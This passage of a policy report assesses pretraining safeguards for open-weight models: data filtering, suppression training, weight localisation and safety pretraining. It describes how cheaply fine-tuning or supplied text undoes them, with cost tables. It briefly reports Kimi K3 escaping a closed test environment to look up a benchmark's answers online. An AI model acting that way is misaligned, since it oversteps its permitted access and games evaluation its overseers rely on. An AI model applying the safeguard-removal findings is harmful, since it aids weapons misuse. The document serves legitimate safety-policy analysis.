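Protein models are a good test of what happens when data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the viral proteins that the filter had removed, for up to 1.3 billion tokens. They scored most models every 500 steps and counted one as recovered when it first matched an unfiltered model of the same size, so the results are ranges. An exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ FLOPs and costs about $3.30 at the prices above.

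| Model size (parameters) | Filling in hidden letters | Predicting the effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs (about 13 cents) | under 0.15 exaFLOPs (50 cents) |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs ($1–1.50) | under 0.15 exaFLOPs (50 cents) |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs ($14–15) | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs ($2–4) |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs ($47–79) | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs ($16–23) |

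Even the highest of these figures overstates the cost of restoring knowledge of the viruses that worry governments, because the hidden-letter column covers a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. At 650 million parameters, restoring knowledge of pathogens on official control lists took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or $4 to $6. The model had caught up on influenza A by the time the team first scored it, at a cost of $2 or less.

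The attacker also loses little of the model's performance on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, fine-tuning increased error on these proteins by less than a tenth of the gap it closed on viral ones. Recovery was incomplete on some individual laboratory datasets, where the restored models still performed worse than the unfiltered ones after all 5,000 steps.

An attacker can also make some progress without viral data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its predictions for viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of measurements, and 33% on another set unrelated to the training material. The unfiltered model also improved when fine-tuned the same way, so the filtered one never caught up with it. Still, this result is less reassuring than the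 one with Wikipedia articles, perhaps because measurements of non-viral proteins are much closer to the missing subject.

The evidence on Evo 2, the filtered DNA model, points the same way but is harder to interpret. Scale, an AI data company that studied the model with Princeton and others, reports that common techniques can recover harmful knowledge from it. Maiwald and colleagues mention earlier work in which fine-tuning on the removed genomes improved some of Evo 2's worrying abilities. Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored.

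AISI, several of whose researchers worked on the protein study, notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes justified releasing weights openly by pointing to filtering. That justification now looks weak for protein models. If a process rule required these developers to filter and then treated their models as safe to publish, someone could still restore the filtered knowledge with less than $100 of compute.

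### Why the estimates disagree

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports the lowest estimate. The paper mainly proposes an additional safeguard, but it also measures filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of the text, trained four language models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on the rest, and then fine-tuned them on medical papers. The smallest filtered model matched its unfiltered counterpart after 130,000 tokens and the largest after 100,000, roughly the length of a novel. By the six-FLOP rule, fine-tuning the largest model to that point took about two seconds on an H100. O'Brien and colleagues used 3,000 times as many tokens and, by their own measure, did not fully close the gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

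Most of this difference probably comes from how each team measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, measured loss on medical papers. Loss is the size of a model's errors in predicting the next token. A model unfamiliar with medical papers makes many errors on their vocabulary and stock phrases, and it can learn those from a small sample without learning which drug treats which disease. The filtered model was also fine-tuned on the same kind of text as the test, while the unfiltered model had received no special training on medical papers, so matching the unfiltered model was fairly easy. The biology proxy test requires particular facts, each of which may appear in only a few documents.

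How hard it is to restore filtered knowledge also depends on the subject and the size of the model. Medicine comes up so often in ordinary writing that even a strict filter leaves some medical knowledge in the model, whereas few web pages discuss how to engineer viral genomes. A model with a few hundred million parameters knows little medicine even without a filter, so a filtered model of that size has little to relearn to match it.

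The studies also chose their training settings differently. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, looked for the settings that would restore each model fastest, as a serious attacker would. O'Brien and colleagues used settings fixed in advance, so a better-tuned attack on their models might well do the same damage with fewer than 305 million tokens.

The size of the advantage over unlearning is uncertain for the same reasons. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford found that document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as a leading unlearning method, while removing individual tokens took 13 times as many. Glarou and Jaggi found a much smaller benefit from removing individual tokens. At their largest model size, it took roughly twice as many tokens to undo as document filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford's figures imply nearly nine times as many. Both teams that compared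 filtering directly with a post-training safeguard found filtering more durable. But the margin for document filtering ranges from 1.5-fold to more than tenfold, and a regulator shouldn't quote the larger figure as if it applied to filtering in general.

### Whether larger models are harder to restore

A law would apply mainly to models far larger than any of these, so it matters how the computation needed to recover filtered knowledge changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover it. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for protein models, and they note the contradiction.

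The studies' findings conflict less than this suggests. Each token of fine-tuning takes more computation in a larger model, so the dollar cost rises with size in either case. The findings differ on whether it rises as fast as the cost of pretraining, and the studies' designs differ on this point too. Glarou and Jaggi, whose results follow the same pattern as Rathi and Radford's, gave each model about 20 tokens of pretraining per parameter. Their largest model therefore received nine times as much text as the smallest, yet it recovered the filtered knowledge from slightly fewer tokens. As a share of pretraining, the tokens needed fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%.

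Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. The two smallest filtered models caught up at filling in hidden letters within 131 million tokens of fine-tuning, or 0.04% of pretraining, while the 3-billion-parameter model needed between 0.25% and 0.42%. Larger models learned faster from each step, but filtering had left them further behind. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the gap on medical questions was about as wide in the smallest model as in the largest, which may be why the number of tokens needed to catch up barely changed with model size.

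The protein trend is also less certain for the larger models than for the smaller ones. The 650-million-parameter model needed about 0.9 to 1 billion tokens, and the model more than four times its size needed 0.8 to 1.3 billion, so the rise may already have been levelling off. But the team stopped pretraining well short of the usual length for these models, while the damage from filtering was still growing.

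No model in these experiments had more than 6.9 billion parameters. The rows after the first in the following table are extrapolations, using a price of $4 per chip-hour and the same assumed efficiency.

| Model | Assumption | Fine-tuning tokens | FLOPs | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters | The attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran | 305 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | $40 |
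| 32 billion (the larger Olmo 3) | Same number of tokens | 305 million | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | $190 |
| 32 billion (the larger Olmo 3) | Same share of pretraining tokens | 3 billion | 5.9 × 10²⁰ | $1,900 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | Same number of tokens | 305 million | 5.1 × 10²¹ | $17,000 |

The estimate for Kimi K3 assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. Most models of that size use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, which would lower the cost. But if restoring the filtered knowledge to such a model took fifty times as many tokens, because it had far more pretraining to catch up with, the cost could approach $1 million. The evidence doesn't rule out either the original estimate, which an individual could afford, or a cost near $1 million, which hardly any individual could.

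The table also shows a weakness in any legal minimum set in dollars. A large model with a poor filter could pass more easily than a small model with an excellent one, simply because the large model is more expensive to train.

### What the dollar figure leaves out

All these prices assume that the attacker already has suitable text, knows how to fine-tune a model and can get hold of the chips.

Chips are a small obstacle for small models, since two were enough for the experiments on 6.9 billion parameters, but a larger one for the biggest models. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes, the memory of 70 H100 chips, and ordinary fine-tuning needs several times that much. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need less, but still more than a home computer has. That would stop a hobbyist or a lone extremist with little money. A company, a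 university group or a well-funded criminal gang could rent the machines, although a cloud provider might ask who they were.

Lack of skill excludes more people, for now. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some actors cannot currently fine-tune a language model. But someone who can strip out refusals already has nearly all the skill needed to fine-tune a filtered model, so filtering adds little to the skill barrier. That barrier is also getting lower. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate biological models from limited public information, and AISI expects them to improve. Fine-tuning a published model is usually easier than rebuilding one.

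Filtering might make a real difference by making data harder to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main bottleneck, citing the more than $200,000 it cost to create the WMDP datasets and tests. They suggest that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert effort. This estimate is rough at best. Part of the $200,000 went on test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, but truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless WMDP papers used as a stand-in. Nobody has yet measured how good the data has to be.

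If they are right, filtering stops people who can handle software but know too little biology to tell a useful virology paper from a useless one. This large group includes many of the people who now remove refusals from open-weight models. A trained virologist could put together a collection far more easily, but already knows much of what the filter took out and would gain less from getting it back. A state weapons programme has virologists, engineers and chips, so filtering would hardly delay it. O'Brien and colleagues say in their post that they don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, and only hope it will be enough against "data-scarce actors".

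For protein models, the data barrier largely disappears because attackers can also use the labelled databases that make filtering easy. Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to the most dangerous sequences or to the models themselves. Their results offer some support for restricting the data. When they removed only some virus families from the training set, the models became worse mainly on those families, so knowledge of the remaining viruses did not make up for the loss. But such restrictions would not affect sequences that people have already downloaded.

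Publishing too much about a filter could also weaken it. A collection of the removed documents is exactly what an attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues did not release theirs, even though the subject was only a proxy, and Maiwald and colleagues released neither their models nor the removed sequences. A disclosure rule should therefore ask developers to describe what they removed and report what difference it made, but let them keep the documents private.

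Only the first person to restore a model faces these barriers. That person can then upload the result for everyone else to download, as with models stripped of their refusals.

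## Other safety measures taken during pretraining

A developer that finds dangerous documents in its training data can filter them out, but it can also train the model to predict them badly, confine what the model learns from them to one part of the network and later delete that part, or rewrite them so that the model learns good conduct along with the facts. A law that mentioned only filtering would leave out these other methods and might forbid some of them.

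### Training against a subject

DETER, the safeguard Glarou and Jaggi propose, adds suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed text. The sample came from the most medical 5% of the original text.

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $\eta$ for the size of a step and $\ell$ for the loss, or prediction error. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which changing the weights increases the error fastest. An ordinary step moves the weights the opposite way:

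$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{kept text}}(\theta).$$

A suppression step moves them along the gradient of the error on medical text:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{medical text}}(\theta).$$

The number $c$ sets the strength of suppression. Glarou and Jaggi used 5 for most of their models and 3 for the largest. (Real training software also rescales each step, which these formulas leave out.)

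The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model then needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
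| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Undoing DETER took about 20 times as much text as undoing filtering alone at the largest model size, and this advantage grew with every increase in size. The model's general ability barely declined. Filtering alone made it worse at biology questions, and DETER increased that loss by about a third.

The 2.09 million tokens are still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text, and at the prices used earlier, fine-tuning on them would take one H100 chip about 40 seconds and cost 4 cents. Multiplying the computing cost by 20 is therefore a small obstacle, but needing 20 times as much text might be a larger one if good text on the dangerous subject is hard to find. Medicine, the proxy for that subject, is a poor guide to this because medical papers are plentiful.

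The advantage was also smaller on medical questions than on predicting medical papers. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08% of the pretraining text, the DETER model still did worse on these questions than the model with document filtering, but no worse than one trained with individual medical tokens removed. They pretrained each model only once, and no other team has published an attack on DETER.

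A side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi shows that testing models only as published could badly mislead a regulator enforcing an outcome rule. Training software keeps a running record of recent adjustments and uses it to scale the next one. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate records for ordinary and suppression steps. When they used a single record in a 113-million-parameter model, suppression raised the error on medical papers by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when the records were separate. Yet fine-tuning restored both models about equally fast.

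### Putting knowledge where the developer can delete it

In ordinary training, any document can change any weight, so a model's knowledge of viruses spreads through the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed controlling which documents change which weights. If text on a dangerous subject changes only a reserved set of weights, the developer can delete that set after training. It can then publish the reduced model and keep the complete one on its own servers for vetted users such as vaccine laboratories.

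Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried this on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with the aim of removing biology. They reserved roughly 2–3% of each layer. When the model trained on a biology article, only the reserved weights changed. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so the model learned to work without them. They trained normally on everything else. At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

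Restoring the localised model's knowledge of biology then took 92 million tokens of biology articles. Undoing a strict filter, which had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, took the same amount, while undoing a leading unlearning method took only 13 million. The localised model also kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. However, localisation slowed training by the equivalent of losing 5–6% of the computation.

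Shilov and colleagues' attacker had to match a model that had trained on all the biology articles in their training set, roughly 137 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker, as described earlier, had a much easier target, so the figure of 92 million doesn't mean that localisation is 44 times as durable as DETER.

Localisation has its clearest advantage over filtering when the developer mislabels documents. A dangerous document that a filter misses can change weights throughout the model. With localisation, the reserved weights soon learn the subject, and unlabelled documents on it then mostly change those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish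 as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. The gain would probably be smaller for weapons, since dangerous virology is much harder to tell from harmless virology than Spanish is from English.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer. The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Virology text always changed the virology modules but changed the shared weights only about half the time.

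Deleting the modules removed a subject about as well as filtering did. The resulting model also resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one, though the attack used only about half a million tokens. A single training run produced five versions of the model, one with no specialist subject and four with one each, while filtering would have needed five runs.

GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. On text about subjects they were supposed to lack knowledge of, the filtered models predicted as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, and the GRAM models only as well as one 60% of the way through. Neither figure could come close to zero, because much of what a small model learns from a virology paper is ordinary English.

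These results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and both methods removed more of the unwanted ability from larger models. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and they don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

The main attraction for a developer of open-weight models is commercial. Maiwald and colleagues also count the second, unrestricted model as an advantage over filtering. But that model creates a new risk, because anyone who stole the deleted weights could restore them to the published model without any training.

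Roland and colleagues tested a simpler way to get two versions of a model. They trained a model on filtered data and then taught each subject to a small set of added weights. This worked about as well as GRAM when they switched on one subject at a time, and less well when they combined several. It may be enough for a developer that wants one public model and one for virologists. But the result also suggests a weakness in filtering. The virology text came from Europe PMC, a repository of biomedical papers, and an outsider could fine-tune the public model on the same papers.

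### Teaching good conduct early

The methods described so far limit a model's knowledge. Refusal training changes only how the model uses its knowledge, which is why it is so easy to remove. Several teams have tried to make good behaviour more durable by teaching it during pretraining.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents from 0 to 5 for harmfulness. They had a language model rewrite the milder ones with explanations and context. In one example, the caption of a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and says why, and then into short pieces of moral education.

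They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixtures, gave them the usual refusal training, and fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Such harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals by accident. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
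| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues also added | 25.1% |
| Moral education also added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags also added | 8.4% |

The tags mark harmful passages in the training text. When the model generates an answer, a procedure discards continuations likely to lead to a tag. Anyone running their own copy of the model can leave that procedure out, so the 8.4% figure is more relevant to hosted models than to published weights.

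The model in the second row, trained only on the safest text, behaved worst. That result may not apply to filters that remove specialist knowledge, because the filter in that experiment removed unpleasant text of all kinds, and a model needs no specialist knowledge to write an insult or a threat. According to the review by Casper and colleagues, filtering out whole fields of science or engineering seems to give durable protection, while filtering aimed at simple tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply, does not.

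Safe behavior learned in pretraining has so far not withstood deliberate attempts to remove it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Maini and colleagues' published model on harmful requests and answers, and it then complied with more than 75% of harmful requests. *Beyond Safe Data* also tests a new method, which inserts a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after about every hundred words of pretraining text so that the model learns to check its own output. After the same kind of attack, this model complied only 7% of the time in a setup where the developer runs the fine-tuning service, mixes in a few safety examples and prompts the model to begin with a verdict. Without the safety examples and the prompt, which no developer can impose on people who have the weights, compliance rose to 79.5%. Even harmless fine-tuning on mathematics raised compliance from zero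 to about 21%.

Alignment pretraining addresses a different danger, that an AI system might deceive people or resist being shut down. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that models pick up such behaviour partly from stories and articles about AI systems that behave badly. They wrote millions of artificial documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well, and made these about 1% of the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. In thousands of test scenarios, each with one good and one bad option, an ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time and the new model 9%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered the figure only to 31%.

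The difference survived post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time and the new one 9%. The new model scored two to four percentage points lower on general tests. Tice and colleagues also report that the effect persisted through harmless fine-tuning, but that it did not stop models from behaving badly across many areas after fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting well in a real task. Above all, the method does little to stop a model from helping a person who wants to make a weapon.

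Teaching conduct during pretraining still has some value for open-weight models. Most people who fine-tune a model don't want to remove its safeguards, and this early training makes them less likely to damage those safeguards by accident. But it shouldn't count as protection against deliberate misuse.

Knowledge and conduct are also hard to separate. Li and colleagues trained a small model on an invented world of drugs and their effects. They removed every text that answered the question of which drug would cause a given harm, but kept information about each drug's side effects. After harmless fine-tuning, the model answered that question 43% of the time by working backwards from the side effects. Removing all mention of harmful effects almost stopped this, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

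### Which methods a rule could name

Filtering is the only one of these methods with a strong case for being named in a rule today. Companies already use it on large models, and several independent teams have measured its effects and how long they last. Localisation has the next strongest case. Its results are consistent across two research groups with some members in common, but its largest test used a model with 5 billion parameters and a weak attack. DETER has one set of results, on a single harmless subject, from a model a fifth of that size. Conduct training has been studied more, but the studies show that it fails against the people a rule for open weights is meant to stop.

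A rule that names filtering could still do harm. DETER uses some of the dangerous documents in every suppression step, and localisation trains on all of them. A developer using either method would therefore break the sample process rule, even if its published model were harder to misuse than a filtered one. Companies would also have little reason to fund research on methods that could not help them comply.

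A drafter could avoid this by allowing filtering "or a method at least as durable". Someone would then have to measure durability, which would require much of what an outcome rule requires. A safe harbour that named filtering would do less damage, since a developer that used another method would lose legal protection but would not break the law. Under a disclosure rule, developers could use any method if they reported it and the results of any fine-tuning attacks.

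Prescribing details such as when to start would be even harder. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) introduced rewritten text and refusals at different points in a run of 600 billion tokens. With ordinary text generation, the safest models were usually those that first saw this material after 20% or 60% of training. With the special procedure that checks for warning tags, starting at the beginning worked best. Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from adding documents in the last 1% of base-model training. In Glarou and Jaggi's 521-million-parameter model, starting late made suppression somewhat harder to undo, while starting early did less damage to its performance in biology.

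New methods are also appearing faster than a legislature could amend a statute. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) examines whether other models can reuse safety that one model learned in pretraining, which might help developers that build on someone else's base model. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (*Steerable by Design*, 2026) pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model with a separate channel that controls what it writes about and that conversation text cannot alter. The model withstood hostile prompts that defeated other ways of steering similar models. They did not test it against changes to the weights, and anyone running their own copy could set the channel however they liked. A rule that rewarded resistance to prompts would favour this design, although the design has not been shown to offer protection once the weights are public.

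## What a filtered model can still do

The cost of retraining a filtered model matters only to people who have to retrain it. Without changing the model's weights, a person who wants help with a subject it never learned can paste in a scientific paper or let it search the web. The model can also reason, and might work out some of the missing material from what its developer left in the training data.

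### Answering from supplied text

O'Brien and colleagues tested the first route with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which they had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in the collection used for their biology proxy test. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested each model both closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

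Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on the open-book exam. Filtering had kept the facts out of the filtered models' weights, but these models could still use them when the text was provided.

The researchers deliberately made the exam easy by supplying the right passage every time. A person planning to make a weapon would have to find the useful papers among thousands, reconcile them and notice what they leave out. A model with almost no knowledge of virology might be little help with these tasks, which the exam didn't test. But the models in the experiment were small and hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger and are far better at interpreting text, so this weakness of filtering probably grows as models improve.

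Prompts that don't contain the answer help much less. O'Brien and colleagues put 16 worked examples before each question and, separately, ran an automated search for a string of characters that would draw out correct answers. The filtered models resisted these attacks better than the unfiltered one, especially on the fill-in version of the proxy test. We would expect this if the filtered models lack the knowledge, since such prompts can only bring out what a model has learned.

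Supplying the text in a prompt also reduces how much data someone has to collect, and the difficulty of collecting data had seemed most likely to make filtering worthwhile. Fine-tuning took thousands of papers, whereas a prompt needs only the few relevant to the question. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October 2026, accepts a million tokens at once, enough for about a hundred scientific papers.

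The user may not even have to find the papers, because much pretraining text comes from the public web, and a model with a search tool can often reach the documents that a filter removed. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a closed test environment and looking up a benchmark's answers online. O'Brien and colleagues expect search to undermine filtering most where harmful information is easy to find.

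### Adding a second safeguard

Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal activity on an unwanted subject. Unlike filtering, it also interferes with the model's use of information on that subject in the prompt, though a little fine-tuning undoes it. When O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their filtered models, the models were less able to answer the biology questions correctly, even with the abstract in the prompt. The combination withstood the team's attacks better than either safeguard alone.

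No tested combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together, probably because each safeguard makes up for the other's weakness only while both are working. Fine-tuning disables the circuit breaking, and the filtered model can then use information in the text it is given.

The second safeguard still helps against people who use a model without modifying it, for example through a company that hosts open-weight models. It helps much less against someone prepared to modify the weights, who is the main concern when regulating their publication.

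An outcome rule would therefore have to state whether testers may give the model relevant text. If they could only fine-tune it, a filtered model would look safer than it is. If they could both fine-tune it and give it relevant text, every model that O'Brien and colleagues built would fail. A legislature might want the second version, but it should know that this would in effect forbid the publication of capable models until someone invented a better defence.

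### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The second route, reasoning from permitted knowledge, is harder to study because it depends on how capable the model is, and few organisations can afford to train a capable model twice to see what a filter changed. The small model that Li and colleagues trained on invented drugs could work backwards from side effects to harmful uses, but only in a simplified, artificial setting. The best full-scale evidence comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro and concerns hacking.

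On its Kimi blog, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. The company gave it far more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes Moonshot's disclosure that the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this ability to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks among the reinforcement learning problems.

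For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It also trained a comparison version with the security data left in. It then tested the models in-house on recently disclosed flaws in real programs, including the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the programs' protections switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

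| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |

The removal had a measurable effect, but a small one compared with the improvement since July. As a share of that improvement, it prevented

$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 17\%.$$

The other five-sixths of the gain remained after the removal. The most plausible source is general coding ability, which rose sharply over the same period. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical command-line work, K3 scored 13% and K3.1 Pro scored 67%. Gains on difficult exam questions and physics problems were much smaller. The extra training had mainly made the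 model better at long jobs, such as writing an exploit, in which it tries something, looks at the result and tries again.

The 9.5-point difference may understate the effect of removing security data. The version that kept the data scored close to the maximum, so a harder test might have shown a larger gap. Even on this test, the removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Maier also notes that the announcement contains no information on the training data, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the removal was.

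Most importantly, Moonshot removed the data only after Kimi K3's main pretraining run, so K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned about security during that run. The figures therefore measure the effect of late removal, and a filter applied from the start might achieve more.

The timing also exposes a gap in the sample process rule, which requires a developer to remove documents before pretraining. Even if that rule covered hacking, it would not have required what Moonshot did. A broad definition of pretraining would include mid-training, but no ordinary definition includes reinforcement learning. A developer could comply with the rule by filtering its pretraining text, then build up the same skill with thousands of practice tasks, which aren't documents in the usual sense. To close this gap, a process rule would have to cover everything a model trains on before publication.

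### Moonshot's case and the outside evidence

Moonshot doesn't claim that K3.1 Pro is harmless. According to AsiaOne, its stated aim is to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that capability should spread gradually, and that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

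The argument has some merit. By Moonshot's figures, the version that kept the security data would have beaten DeepSeek's open-weight model, while the released version falls slightly below it. An attacker who could already download the DeepSeek model gains little from a second one that is no better at exploits. Defenders benefit from a capable model they can run privately, as Hugging Face found when it investigated a break-in at the company.

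But a promise to stay behind the closed frontier sets no fixed limit on capability, because the level that Moonshot considers acceptable to publish rises as closed models improve. A three-month delay protects only those who use it to find and repair their flaws, and the neglected old systems that Moonshot hopes to help are the least likely to be repaired in time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", even while those models trail the closed ones.

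Moonshot wrote and ran the test itself and hasn't published it. Maier points out that nobody outside the company can check the comparison with closed models that its case depends on. Outsiders can't check the with-and-without comparison either, because Moonshot released only one of the two versions.

The results for Kimi K3 suggest that Moonshot's in-house test is fairly lenient. K3 solved a third of its tasks, each of which required running code of the attacker's choosing. K3 never achieved this in the UK AISI / CAISI browser test, though the targets differed, and the hint and three attempts Moonshot allowed may have helped. We therefore can't infer much from an 81% score on Moonshot's test about how K3.1 Pro would do on the government one.

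Outside scores show that K3.1 Pro remained very capable in security after the removal. Franzen reports that it scored 95% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, one of Artificial Analysis's security tests, up from 58% for K3. On the firm's broader Cyber Index, it scored 64%, up from 41% for K3. Artificial Analysis (2026) designed that index to measure how well models find and fix vulnerabilities, which is closer to a defender's work than an attacker's. These scores don't show how much capability the removal took away, because they don't include the version without it.

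They also contain weak evidence in Moonshot's favour. K3.1 Pro beat a version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on the Cyber Index, by 64% to 57%, but lost to V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's exploit test. One would expect this pattern if removing the security data had weakened attack more than defence, but two tests from different organisations could easily produce it for other reasons.

All these scores date from October, when only the hosted model was available. Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face. No outside test of how well the published model writes exploits appears to have come out since.

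The browser test would be a good place to start. The top American models averaged 76.2% on it in July (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A score well below that for K3.1 Pro would support Moonshot's claim to be at least three months behind, and a higher score would count heavily against it.

### Why biology may be different

Filtering seems to have worked much better on biology than on hacking, which makes sense because a model can run an exploit and see immediately whether it works. It can therefore improve through practice even if it has never seen a document about hacking. But whether a particular change makes a virus more dangerous depends on facts that somebody had to discover in a laboratory, and a model that has never seen those facts cannot check its guesses by running a program.

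Filtering works on scientific facts but not on tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect, along similar lines, that this is because only the facts are precise and come from a small part of the training data. They wrote about toxic text rather than hacking, but the same distinction applies to exploit writing. It requires some precise facts, such as how a given operating system arranges its memory, and a great deal of general skill that comes from ordinary code.

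Hacking skills also overlap more with legitimate work than knowledge of viral genomes does. A programmer who wants a model to repair a memory error needs it to recognise the error, which is the first step in exploiting it. Coding is also among the main things customers pay for. Most users of a general-purpose model never ask about viral genomes, so a developer can remove that subject and lose few customers, though these would include some vaccine researchers.

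Still, the evidence for the contrast is weaker than the reasoning. The biology experiment filtered a small model's training data from the start and tested the model with an exam on facts. Moonshot used a model about 400 times larger, removed material late, and tested the model on practical tasks. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap in results. Filtering also worked when Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity text from small models' training data and measured how well the models predicted such text. A small filtered model would probably fail a written exam on hacking, just as O'Brien and colleagues' models failed one on biology.

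Also, no one knows how well a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro could make up for the biology filtered out of its training data. It would still know chemistry, cell biology and statistics, and it could plan experiments and interpret the results users reported. It could infer some of the missing facts from these, and a more capable model could probably infer more. Removing enough general science to prevent this would ruin the model for legitimate research.

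The case against relying on data removal for hacking is therefore stronger than the case for relying on it in biology. A process rule limited to biological weapons would at least cover a subject where filtering has worked well in experiments. Extending the rule to hacking would require developers to do roughly what Moonshot did, and Moonshot's model still solved four-fifths of the tasks.

### O'Brien's change of mind

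In the autumn of 2026, O'Brien publicly reassessed his work. He wrote that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune a model on the missing material or supply it in the prompt. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution and that *Deep Ignorance* had been too optimistic. He thought the paper should have put more weight on how the safeguard fails.

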